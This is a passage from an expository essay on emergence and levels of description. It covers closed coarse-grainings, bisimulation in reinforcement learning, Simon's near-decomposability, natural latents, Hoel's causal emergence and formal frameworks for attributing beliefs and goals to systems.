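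It would help to know in advance where to look for closed levels. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, argues that they often come from symmetries, which are changes that make no difference to how a system behaves. Imagine a gas of 40 particles in two connected chambers. At each step, one particle chosen at random may move to the other chamber. Swapping the labels of two particles makes no difference to the odds. In general, a change g is a symmetry of a Markov chain if

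p(g·x′ | g·x) = p(x′ | x)

for all states x and x′, where g·x is the state that results from applying g to x. Rosas proves that if we group all the states that symmetries turn into one another, we get a closed level. In the gas, this leaves only the number of particles in each chamber. The 40 particles have about a trillion possible arrangements, but there are only 41 possible counts.

Using fewer of the symmetries gives levels in between. If ten of the particles are red, and we swap red particles only with red ones and the rest only among themselves, we get a closed level with 341 states that counts the two groups separately. Different choices of symmetries (subgroups) therefore give a hierarchy of levels.

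The same grouping makes it easier to track a system through noisy measurements. Rosas estimates that a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 14 days to update the probabilities of all arrangements of 40 particles once. Updating the probabilities of the 41 counts would take a few millionths of a billionth of a second. The faster method is somewhat less accurate in this case because it uses only the total of the measurements and ignores which particle each one came from.

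Rosas also tested the idea on Hopfield networks of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. One of the levels he derived from these symmetries records which letter the network's state resembles, whatever its orientation. The current state of such levels predicted their state 250 steps later much better than was the case for random groupings of the same size. This is a fairly easy test, since almost any sensible grouping should beat a random one, and Rosas had built the symmetries into the stored patterns.

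Closed levels can also arise without symmetry, as Rosas notes. In the original three-state chain, grouping a and b gives a closed level even though they are not interchangeable. The chain stays in state a 50% of the time and in state b 70% of the time.

### Closed descriptions of training

Training also has a low-level state, the values of all a network's parameters. Researchers would like to predict how training will proceed from a few summary quantities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, give a condition for this to be possible: if two networks have the same values for the summary quantities, those quantities must also change at the same rate in both.

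The network's outputs alone generally do not meet this condition. Wang and colleagues show this with a network that outputs the product of its two weights and is trained towards an output of 2. The output is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 2 and ½, but it initially rises at a rate of 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second, because the rate depends on the sum of the squared weights. Adding that sum to the description makes it closed, but the description then contains two numbers and is no shorter than a list of the two weights.

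Wang and colleagues do get a much smaller description of a larger network, which has 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters and is trained on three inputs. They sort the neurons into three groups by which inputs activate them and keep five averages for each group, such as the average product of a neuron's input and output weights. From these 15 numbers, they predicted the network's outputs during training with an error of about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's precision.

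This result holds only while no neuron switches between active and inactive on a training input, so Wang and colleagues followed training for a short period in which none did. It also assumes smooth, continuous training on all the data at once, and does not extend to smooth activation functions such as GELU. The 15 numbers determine the outputs only for the three training inputs. A description that gives such a network's exact output for every possible input generally needs at least two numbers per neuron, compared with the neuron's three parameters. So a level can be much smaller than the network if we use it to answer only a few questions.

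### Actions, rewards and the choice of level

The systems considered so far run by themselves, but an agent chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This is a Markov chain in which the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, and each action earns a reward.

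*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the standard way of simplifying such a process, bisimulation, back to lumpability, which Kemeny and Snell described in 1960. We may group two states s and s′ only if, for every action m and every group of states C,

r(s, m) = r(s′, m)

P(C | s, m) = P(C | s′, m)

where r is the immediate reward and P(C | s, m) is the total probability of moving into C. The second condition is lumpability again, applied to each action separately. The first is new, and it makes the right level depend on the goal.

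Suppose a robot moves around a room of 20 squares that contains a lamp. A full description has 40 states, because the lamp can be on or off whichever square the robot is in. The robot's map leaves out the lamp, so it has only 20. If the robot earns a reward for reaching the door, the map is good enough, because the lamp affects neither the robot's movements nor its reward. If the robot instead earns a reward for lighting the room, pressing the switch earns the reward when the lamp is off but darkens the room when the lamp is on. The map treats these two states as one, so the robot cannot tell from it whether to press the switch.

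The map predicts the robot's future positions equally well in both tasks, so it is a closed level for both. It fails for the second task because it leaves out what the reward depends on. The robot's sensors matter as well as its goal. If the robot needs light for its camera, the lamp affects its movements, and the map will not be adequate even for reaching the door.

*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the similar example of a description that records where the dishes in a room are and how dirty they are, but leaves out the wallpaper.

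Rewards also help to rule out trivial levels. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that a system trained only to predict its own simplified states may learn to map every situation to 0, which makes its predictions always correct but useless. This mapping puts every situation in one group, and a level with only one group is always closed. Requiring the simplified states to predict rewards as well prevents this, as long as the rewards vary.

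Bisimulation is demanding because it covers every action, including ones that a sensible agent would never take. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes Li, Walsh and Littman's (2006) ordering of simplifications, in which bisimulation is the most detailed and the least detailed groups all states that have the same best action. If a robot has to reach a door at the right-hand end of a corridor, the least detailed level puts every square in one group, because the best action is always to move right. This is enough for the robot to act well, but the level is not closed if we also want to predict when it will arrive, since moving right reaches the door from the last square and not from the first. A level that is detailed enough for choosing actions may therefore be too coarse for predicting their results.

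A common compromise is to group states that are only nearly equivalent. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Dean and Givan with a version of bisimulation that allows rewards and transition probabilities to differ by up to a chosen amount. If b led to c with probability 0.21 instead of 0.2 in the original three-state chain, we could still group a and b. Small errors might add up over a long plan, so the acceptable difference depends on how far ahead the agent has to look.

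The engineers who train a robot know its reward and can choose a level to suit it, but an observer trying to work out its goal has to choose a level first, and a poor choice can lead her to infer the wrong goal. If she records only the robot's position, she will see it go to the square with the switch and may conclude that it wants to be there, and so wrongly expect it to go there even when the lamp is already on.

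## Robust levels

A closed level can still be fragile. The current overlaps in a Hopfield network are enough to predict later ones exactly, but only while the connections keep the strengths set by the storage formula. If a few connections are damaged, the overlaps are no longer enough. A level is robust if its regularities survive changes in the system's parts, in its conditions, or in how it is measured. A level can survive one of these changes and not another. For example, a watch shows the same time to everyone who reads it, but it stops if its spring breaks.

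### Two watchmakers

Newell's colleague Herbert Simon used a story about watchmakers to explain why so many complex systems consist of stable parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), Hora and Tempus both make watches with about 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by phone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

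Suppose the phone has a 1 in 100 chance of ringing while either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which happens about 4 times in 100,000 attempts. Hora has to finish 111 subassemblies, but he succeeds at each about 90% of the time. Simon also estimated that an interruption costs Tempus the work on 100 parts and Hora the work on 5. He combined these figures as

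(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000

and concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. This is roughly twice too high, because it counts only the work that interruptions destroy, and Hora spends most of his time on subassemblies that he finishes. If we count every part that each man adds, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions per watch and Hora about 1,170, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long.

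Simon thought that complex systems evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, though he did not take the number seriously as an estimate for biology. Most of the complex systems we find should therefore be hierarchies of parts within parts. He saw the same pattern in problem solving. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each takes about 50 billion billion tries to open by trial and error, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at the right setting.

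Stable subassemblies limit the damage from an interruption, but a finished watch needs spare capacity to keep running when parts fail. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives the example of the internet, which survives random failures because most of its working machines stay connected. In the simplest model, which links machines at random, a large connected cluster exists as long as each machine has more than one link on average. If the average is four and half the machines fail, the survivors have two working links each on average, and about 80% of them are still in one cluster. "The network is connected" is therefore a much more robust description than any list of which machines are working.

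### Rooms and cubicles

Simon also explained why modules make high-level prediction possible. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. His example is a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles.

Suppose one room has two cubicles of equal size at 10°C and 30°C, and another room has two at 14°C and 18°C. After a few hours, the first room will be at about 20°C throughout and the second at about 16°C. After a few days, the whole building will be at about 18°C. The temperature within each room evens out almost independently of the other room. After that, each room affects the other only through its overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest of the process.

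The room temperatures are a nearly closed level only after the first few hours. Until then, the heat that passes through a thick wall depends on which cubicles are next to it. The level is robust to replacing a partition, which changes how quickly one room evens out but has little effect afterwards. Knocking a large hole in a thick wall would ruin the prediction, because heat would then move between the rooms as fast as it moves within them.

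Simon pointed out that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny minority of all conceivable systems, although he thought they were common in nature. His examples include molecules, whose internal bonds are stronger than the forces between molecules, and organisations, whose members deal mostly with colleagues in their own departments. McKenzie similarly recommends looking for an intermediate scale at which new entities form and interact only weakly.

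Some systems do not divide neatly into parts. Simon noted that consumers are strongly linked to most industries, so they are not clearly separated from the rest of the economy. *Complex systems* (2011), an essay on his work, objects that trade unions and business lobby groups play a large part in politics but are not contained in the state. A lobby group may influence a government's policy and a company's strategy at the same time, so it does not belong inside either the government or the company.

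### New conditions and new materials

The philosopher William Wimsatt called something robust if we can detect, measure or derive it by several independent means. Temperature is robust because we can measure it by the expansion of mercury, the electrical resistance of a wire, or infrared radiation. These methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to agree by mistake.

Agreement between methods is persuasive when their errors are independent. Suppose three methods each have a 10% chance of reporting something that is not there. All three will be wrong together once in 1,000 cases if their errors are independent, but could be wrong together once in ten if they share a faulty calibration. Two methods for studying a neural network may rely on the same set of test inputs, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears.

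The philosopher James Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance is about causes instead of detection. Low-level details are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if they make no further difference to it once we fix the high-level variable. Write H for the high-level variable, L for the low-level details, and E for the effect. The condition is that, for every l compatible with h,

P(E | set H = h and L = l) = P(E | set H = h)

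The details may still matter, because changing them can change H. For example, speeding up the molecules of a gas raises its temperature and so its pressure. But if we fix the temperature, volume and amount of gas, the pressure hardly depends on which molecules are the fast ones. Total cholesterol fails the test, because the proportions of LDL and HDL affect the risk of heart disease even when the total is fixed.

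Conditional irrelevance is always relative to a particular effect. If a delivery robot has taken route A, its choice of road within that route may make no difference to whether the parcel arrives but still affect how much power the robot uses. Unlike closure, conditional irrelevance concerns what happens when we set the variables, so a record of past behaviour is not enough to establish it.

It is also usually approximate. Rizi gives the fractional uncertainty in a system's temperature as 1/√N, where N is the number of particles. This is 10% for 100 particles and one part in 100 billion for 10²² particles, roughly the number in half a litre of air. The same high-level description can therefore be excellent for a large system and poor for a small one made of the same material.

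In physics, even very different materials can follow the same laws. A heated magnet loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. Near that temperature, it follows the same mathematical laws as a liquid near the point where it becomes indistinguishable from a gas. This holds only near the critical point, so this level of description is robust to a large change of material within a narrow range of conditions.

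### Two observers with different models

A high-level variable may also be robust because different observers would all have to include it in their models. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when this is guaranteed. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables (variables in a model that nobody observes directly). Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses.

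The answer depends on two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- *Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, or P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Λ then accounts for everything that connects the two observations.
- *Redundancy* means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

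Suppose a tank of water is always at a whole number of degrees, and two thermometers have independent errors of less than half a degree. If the readings are 20.3 and 19.8, we can round either to get the true temperature, 20, so the temperature meets the redundancy condition. Once we know the temperature, one reading doesn't help us predict the other, so the temperature also meets the mediation condition.

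Bob may describe the tank with a quite different latent variable, such as one that combines the temperature in Fahrenheit and the exact error of the first thermometer. Alice's temperature is still a function of his variable, because she can ignore the error and convert the units.

Any latent variable that Bob could use must determine the temperature. If one of its values were compatible with both 20 and 21 degrees, the two readings could round to either number but would always round to the same one. The readings would then still be connected after we knew Bob's variable, so it would not meet the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove more generally that any variable that meets the mediation condition determines every variable that meets the redundancy condition.

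They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use either reading as his latent variable, because the two readings are independent given either one. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of each reading alone, which is the redundancy condition. When Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can work out the other's.

Real measurements meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. Let ε_med be the error in the mediation condition, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains after we see either observation alone. Anyone who knows the mediating variable is then uncertain about the redundant one by at most

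ε_med + 2ε_red

In a worked example, a coin has an unknown bias that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the bias is very close to ½, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that the bias, like any other variable that fully explains the connection between the batches, determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

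The bias itself fits the conditions less well. If we round it to the nearest 10%, we can usually work it out from either batch, but it doesn't account for everything the batches have in common, because both also tend to show whether the exact bias was nearer 46% or 54%. If we round it to the nearest 0.1%, it accounts for nearly everything they have in common, but neither batch is long enough for us to work it out. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent, and it may be a useful one, but no amount of rounding makes both errors very small.

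The results depend on several assumptions. Alice and Bob must agree about how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, because a different division may have a different natural latent or none. They must also make the same predictions about both parts. The error bound allows for imperfect mediation and redundancy but not for differences in their predictions, and a person and an AI system would disagree about a great deal. Finally, each agent's latent variable must account for all or nearly all of what connects the two parts.

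Many connected observations have no exact natural latent. A father and son have correlated heights because they share genes, but nobody can infer those genes from either height. The redundancy condition also excludes anything recorded in only one place. A password may determine whether a computer lets someone in, but it is not redundant if only one file contains it.

When a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables. They also expect many kinds of minds to arrive at natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that connects two observations and the largest one that either observation reveals. Their expectation is plausible for a system with limited memory or unreliable inputs, but it is an intuition, not part of the proof.

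### Can a high level have more causal power?

On all these accounts, a good high-level description leaves out details without losing anything important. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2016) argued for the stronger claim that a high-level model can be more informative about a system's causal structure than a complete low-level model. He calls this causal emergence.

The claim relies on a measure called effective information, which Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi used in their theory of causal emergence in 2013. To calculate it, we set the system to each of its n possible states equally often and ask how much the state we chose tells us about the next one:

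effective information = H(next state) − average of H(next state | chosen state)

Here H is uncertainty in bits, so this is the mutual information between the chosen state and the next state. It is high if each state has a definite effect and different states have different effects.

Suppose a system has eight states. If it is in one of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, and if it is in the eighth, it stays there. If we set the system to each state equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the eight, so our uncertainty about it is 3 bits. Knowing that we chose one of the first seven reduces this uncertainty only to log₂7, or about 2.81 bits, while knowing that we chose the eighth reduces it to 0. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the effective information is 3 − 2.46 ≈ 0.54 bits.

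We can also describe the system with two states, "one of the seven" and "the eighth", each of which always leads to itself. If we set the system to each state equally often, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the current state removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, almost twice that of the low-level description.

Few people would deny that this is a good high-level description. It is closed, and it is an exact natural latent between the present state and the next one, because either state reveals the group and nothing else connects them. People disagree about whether the extra 0.46 bits show that the high level has more causal power. Hoel thinks they do. He compares a high level to a code that protects a message sent over a noisy line, since the groups are reliable causes even though the individual states are noisy ones.

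### The choice of interventions

Critics object that the two calculations use different interventions. We set the eighth state one time in eight at the low level, but half the time at the high level. If we also choose the eighth state half the time at the low level, and each of the other seven one time in 14, our initial uncertainty about the next state is about 2.40 bits. Knowing the chosen state reduces this to about 1.40 bits on average, so the low level also has exactly 1 bit.

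If we set the eighth state one time in eight at both levels, both also have the same value, 0.54 bits. The apparent gain comes entirely from changing how often we set each state.

This holds beyond the example. Summarising two variables can never increase the information that one gives about the other, a standard result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. If both levels use the same pattern of interventions, the high-level variables can therefore give at most as much information about each other as the low-level variables do.

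Grouping states that have different effects can also raise the measure. Suppose state a leads to a or b with equal probability, state b leads to a or b with probability 0.4 each and to c with probability 0.2, and state c always leads to itself. The full description has about 0.73 bits of effective information, and grouping a with b raises this to about 0.76. But setting the system to "a or b" has no single effect, since the probability of reaching c is 0 from a and 0.2 from b. This is the same problem as with total cholesterol, and the measure hides it by averaging the two probabilities.

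The preferred level may also depend on how often we observe the system. Suppose a and b each have an 80% chance of staying the same and a 20% chance of changing into the other, while c never changes. Over one step, the full description has 1.10 bits and the description that groups a with b has 1 bit, so the low level is preferred. Over two steps, the full description has 0.98 bits and the grouped one still has 1, so the high level is preferred. This switch is reasonable if we want a convenient description, because the difference between a and b fades over time, but it is awkward for the view that the measure reveals which level has the most causal power, since the system itself has not changed.

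### Hoel's revised theory

In his 2025 revision, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel accepts that a theory of causal emergence should not depend on setting every state equally often. He starts instead from two features of causes. A cause is sufficient for an effect to the extent that it makes the effect likely, and necessary to the extent that the effect would be unlikely without it. In his example, a thermostat reads 20°C. The room's temperature was necessary for this reading, but the exact arrangement of the molecules in the room was not, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

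One version of his new score uses broader measures of the same two features:

score = determinism + specificity − 1

Determinism is 1 when every state has a definite effect, and specificity is 1 when every state has a different effect. When we substitute Hoel's formulas for the two terms, the score turns out to be the mutual information between the chosen state and the next, divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states at that level. We divide by 3 for the eight-state description and by 1 for the two-state one:

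| How often we set the eighth state | Information at either level | Low-level score | High-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 0.33 | 1 |

The high level now scores better even when both levels use the same interventions. Hoel makes this point in his reply to the critics, using a system in which both levels have their naturally occurring probabilities. He still recommends setting all the states of a level equally often. Otherwise, he argues, we would have to weight the positions of a light switch by the number of atoms involved. An engineer testing a switch would agree, but that is a reason to choose interventions that suit her question, which will not always be equally weighted.

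The revision therefore meets the objection as the critics stated it, but it does not show that the high level has any additional influence. In each row of the table, both levels carry the same amount of information, and the high level scores better only because it has fewer states. The score is probably best understood as a measure of efficiency, meaning how much of a description's detail affects what happens next.

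Hoel could reply that sufficiency also rises at the high level, and that calculating it doesn't involve dividing by the number of states. Each of the seven states makes any particular next state only 1/7 likely, but the group is certain to lead to itself. However, this comparison changes the effect as well as the cause. "One of the seven" is easier to bring about than any particular state, and each of the seven states is also certain to bring it about.

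Two systems with eight states illustrate a strength and a weakness of the new score. In the first, the states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within whichever group it is in. Effective information is 1 bit at both levels, so there is no causal emergence under the original theory, but the new score rises from 1/3 at the low level to 1 at the high level. In the second system, the state never changes. The new score is 1 at both levels, although the low-level state carries 3 bits of information about the next one and the high-level state carries only 1 bit.

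The revised theory has other advantages. Hoel discards high-level descriptions whose behaviour is inconsistent with the low level, which should exclude groups like a and b in the example where only b can lead to c. The original theory selected a single best level, whereas in the new one Hoel follows a path from the most detailed description to a less detailed one and records how much the score rises at each step. He calls the spread of these gains emergent complexity. In his examples it is 1.67 bits for a system whose gains come mostly at the last step and 2.07 bits for a similar system with more structure at intermediate levels. The figures depend on the path chosen. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the theory from a single path to the whole hierarchy of a system's levels.

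Other measures of emergence may rank the same system differently. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, therefore define emergence as an improvement in a specified property under a specified coarse-graining. In one of their examples, grouping a network's 450 nodes into 9 communities increases the density of connections, but the same reduction in another network decreases it. It seems right to state Hoel's result relative to a specified property and coarse-graining too. A high level can describe causes more efficiently in a specific respect, but we need not conclude that it has causal powers the low level lacks.

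### Robustness in trained networks

Researchers have tested conditional irrelevance on trained networks more directly than the other ideas, though not usually by that name. When Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons' activity with values from their formulas, they removed all the detail that the formulas leave out, and the network still got just as many sums right. An interchange intervention can test the same thing. If some neurons store x + y, copying their activity from a run with 4 and 5 should have the same effect as copying it from a run with 3 and 6, because both sums are 9. Any difference would show that something besides the sum matters. The tests on Alpaca also covered changed conditions, using new inputs and instructions.

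The evidence on near-decomposability is mixed. In the network that adds modulo 113, the single-frequency groups of neurons look modular, but the network needs all five frequencies, so the groups are not spare copies of each other. Other networks use the same parts for different tasks, rather than giving each task its own "room" in Simon's sense. Some small transformers share parts between addition and subtraction, and Llama-3.1-8B shares parts between tasks involving months, days and hours.

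By Wimsatt's standard, the function these small networks compute is robust, and the algorithm they use is less so. Every test shows that they add, but different measurements of the same network have supported different algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza.

The evidence for natural latents is indirect. Wentworth and Lorell point out that researchers have found many recognisable concepts inside networks, that parts of different networks can sometimes be combined successfully, and that separately trained networks seem to develop similar internal representations. Convergence on natural latents would explain these findings, but so could training on similar data with similar methods. A stricter test would be to take a variable from one network, check that it meets the mediation and redundancy conditions for two parts of the data, and see whether a second network's variables determine it.

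Hoel demonstrates his revised theory on Markov chains with a handful of states, and cites applications of the original theory to brain scans and gene networks. A large neural network has too many possible groupings to search exhaustively, since even a layer of ten on-off neurons has 1,024 states to group. Hoel describes shortcuts that estimate the gain without searching every level. A high level also has less noise to remove in a neural network, because the calculation from one layer to the next is normally deterministic. If we describe that calculation in full, determinism is already 1, so the score can rise only because different patterns of activity have the same effect.

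## Goals as an interpretation of behaviour

We can treat a goal attribution much like an alignment map, except that it matches a system with a rational agent that has certain beliefs and desires. Arbitrary maps are as much of a problem here as they are for algorithms, so we need to know which maps to allow.

### Goals as real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave a more realist account of beliefs and goals than he had twenty years earlier. He had often compared them to centres of gravity, and critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions. The Earth and the Moon do not really attract each other as two points, although the assumption is good enough for many calculations. If goals were like that, attributing one would only be a convenient way to get predictions. Smith added that Dennett could not have meant this,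 because Dennett also insisted that the intentional stance reveals a real pattern. Fred Dretske, however, considered centres of gravity real.

Dennett's reply, which he called mild realism, starts from a simpler kind of pattern. A printer produces ten rows of 90 dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, so that the page shows five black squares. Random noise then changes some of the dots. We can describe the result exactly by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the squares and listing the exceptions. Identifying one dot in 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing nine exceptions takes only about 90. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

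That last condition can matter. If the noise changes a quarter of the dots, listing all 225 exceptions takes about 2,250 bits, more than the full list takes. But a code that uses the fact that three-quarters of the dots are unchanged takes only about 730 bits. By Dennett's criterion, the squares are therefore still a real pattern, even for someone who would never think of such a code. Observers with different eyes or interests notice different patterns, but they do not create those patterns.

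Dennett thought that an observer taking the intentional stance could usually rule out about 90% of the legal moves in chess. Someone recording a game could therefore save about 3.3 bits per move, or about 270 bits over 80 moves, by assuming that both players want to win. She would also have to describe how a sensible player chooses a move, but she could use the same description for any number of games. If she saves more bits than the description takes up, the players' goals are part of a real pattern in the moves. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that goals are only tools for the observer, because an observer's wishes cannot make a description shorter.

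However, the criterion shows only that there is a pattern, and the pattern need not involve a goal. A stone's position is very easy to compress, since "it stays where it is" covers the whole record, and adding that the stone wants to stay there doesn't make the description any shorter. The philosopher James McAllister notes that Dennett also proposed a second criterion, projectability, which requires a real pattern to carry over to new cases, but the stone's pattern meets that criterion too.

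Describing a record of behaviour also differs from describing the policy that produced it. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later book by Dennett, points out that randomness is easy to compress if we only want to reproduce the statistics. If a program chooses its opening move by tossing a fair coin, one line is enough to state its policy, even though a long list of its openings has no description shorter than itself.

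### Beliefs in a thermostat

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, take a different approach. Instead of comparing how well different descriptions predict, they ask whether the known workings of a machine are consistent with beliefs and a goal. An interpretation has three ingredients:

1. *A machine.* At each step it is in an internal state m, which determines its output ω(m). It then receives an input i and moves to a new state m′, possibly at random.
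2. *A decision problem with hidden states*, known as a partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP. The world is in a state h that the agent cannot see. If the agent takes action a, the world moves to state h′ and sends the agent input i with probability κ(h′, i | h, a). Each combination of hidden state and action earns a reward, and later rewards count for less.
3. *An interpretation map* ψ, which assigns a belief to each internal state. ψ(h | m) is the probability that the agent gives to h when the machine is in state m. Several internal states can share a belief, so the map may also be a coarse-graining.

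Biehl and Virgo permit the map if it meets two conditions. First, beliefs must update correctly. Whenever input i takes the machine from m to m′, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives:

ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ_h κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m) / Σ_h Σ_h″ κ(h″, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m)

The top line is the probability of reaching h′ and receiving i, and the bottom line is the total probability of receiving i. Second, actions must be optimal. If π\* is the policy that earns the most expected reward from any given belief, then

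ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m))

A thermostat might have two internal states. Whatever state it was in before, a reading of "cold" puts it in state 1, where it runs the heater, and a reading of "warm" puts it in state 2, where the heater is off.

For the decision problem, suppose the room is either cold or warm and the sensor is right 90% of the time. While the heater is on, a warm room stays warm, and a cold one warms up with probability 4/9 at each step. While it is off, a cold room stays cold, and a warm one cools down with probability 4/9 at each step. The agent earns 1 point for each step in which it heats a cold room or leaves a warm one unheated, and each step of delay reduces the value of a point by 20%. We map state 1 to a 90% probability that the room is cold, and state 2 to a 10% probability that it is cold.

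In state 1 the heater is on, so the probability that the room will be cold at the next step is 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. If the next reading is "cold", Bayes' rule gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

which is the belief we assigned to state 1. If the reading is "warm", the result is 0.1, the belief for state 2. In state 2 the heater is off, and the probability of a cold room at the next step is 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5 again, so the same calculation applies. The beliefs update correctly.

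The actions are also optimal. The thermostat earns 0.9 points per step on average. If it did the opposite once, it would earn only 0.1 points on average for that step, a loss of 0.8. No policy can earn more than 1 point per step, so it could gain at most 0.1 at each later step. After the reduction for delay, these gains are worth at most 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.4, which is less than the 0.8 lost.

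The conditions can also fail. Suppose the room changes more slowly, with probabilities of 1/9 instead of 4/9, so that earlier readings matter more. If we keep the same two starting beliefs, a "cold" reading should now lead to a 97% probability of a cold room if the thermostat was in state 1, but only 69% if it was in state 2. State 1 would have to represent both probabilities, and no other choice of beliefs solves the problem. The thermostat might still behave sensibly in such a room, but we could not interpret its two states as exact beliefs about the room.

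Biehl and Virgo prove that less trivial machines can also meet the conditions, using a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Their machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. Its output changes when the number reaches 0.1188.

An interpretation can be consistent but incorrect. The thermostat would still meet both conditions if we moved its sensor to another building or disconnected its heater, because the conditions involve only the machine and the imagined room. Biehl and Virgo see this as an advantage, since an agent can reason well from a mistaken picture of the world. They contrast their approach with work on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience. That work usually derives the attributed beliefs from a system's actual surroundings.

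The definition is too strict because it requires exact updating, which excludes any system that only approximates Bayes' rule. It is also too loose, because it allows a trivial interpretation of every machine. If the decision problem has only one hidden state and gives the same reward for every action, both conditions hold automatically, since there is nothing to learn and every action is optimal.

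### Interpreting behaviour alone

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) leave out the system's internal states and start from its policy, which they assume the observer knows completely. They imagine coupling the system to an environment that receives its actions and returns sensor values. At each step the environment also records whether success has occurred, though the system may never find this out. The goal is to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once. An observer may attribute the environment to the system if its policy is optimal for that environment.

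This environment represents both what the system supposedly believes and what it supposedly wants, and the two are hard to separate. Suppose an agent needs only one success, and its first step leads to one of two situations that it cannot tell apart. With probability 90% it succeeds and enters situation X, where only action A would bring another success. With probability 10% it fails and enters situation Y, where only action B would bring success. The optimal action is B, because in X the agent already has the success it needs. The agent therefore acts as if it were certain to be in Y, and an observer who expected it to choose the action suited to the more likely situation would wrongly predict A.

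McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding rule value-laden filtering. We update the beliefs we attribute to an optimal agent by applying Bayes' rule to what it has sensed and done, while also assuming that it has not yet succeeded. If we prefer ordinary updating, we can always attribute a modified environment in which success can happen only once. The agent's behaviour fits both attributions equally well.

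Every system has at least one permitted attribution. For example, if success is impossible, every policy is optimal, because all of them succeed with probability 0. We might exclude such cases by requiring the system's policy to be the only optimal one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that some environment meets this requirement if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance.

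A random policy is never the only optimal one. If a system goes left half the time and right half the time, its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for always going left and always going right. If that average is the best possible result, both of those policies must do equally well, so they are optimal too. A deterministic policy can be the only optimal one, because we can invent an environment in which any departure from it removes all chance of success. For instance, we can interpret a vending machine as an agent that believes any change in its behaviour would make it fail for ever.

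McGregor and colleagues describe this as a kind of no-go theorem for telling agents from other systems by their behaviour. They doubt that beliefs like the vending machine's would ever help explain a real agent, but their framework cannot rank one permitted attribution above another. They suspect that a ranking will have to account for an agent's limited abilities, a subject known as bounded rationality.

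In their framework, a limited agent needs only to follow the best policy in a restricted set, such as policies without memory. A simple version of the absent-minded driver, a problem from game theory, illustrates this. To get home, a driver has to pass the first exit and take the second, but he cannot tell them apart or remember whether he has passed one. If he takes each exit he reaches with probability q, he gets home with probability (1 − q)q. This is 0 if he always exits or never does, and highest, at ¼, when q is ½. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory, so a random policy can be uniquely optimal for a limited agent. However, we cannot always attribute to such agents beliefs that update in the usual way.

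### Beliefs and desires from optimal control

These frameworks assume that an agent has beliefs and desires. In 2026 Rosas argued that we can derive the division between them from classic theorems of optimal control and reinforcement learning, and regard both as properties of optimal policies.

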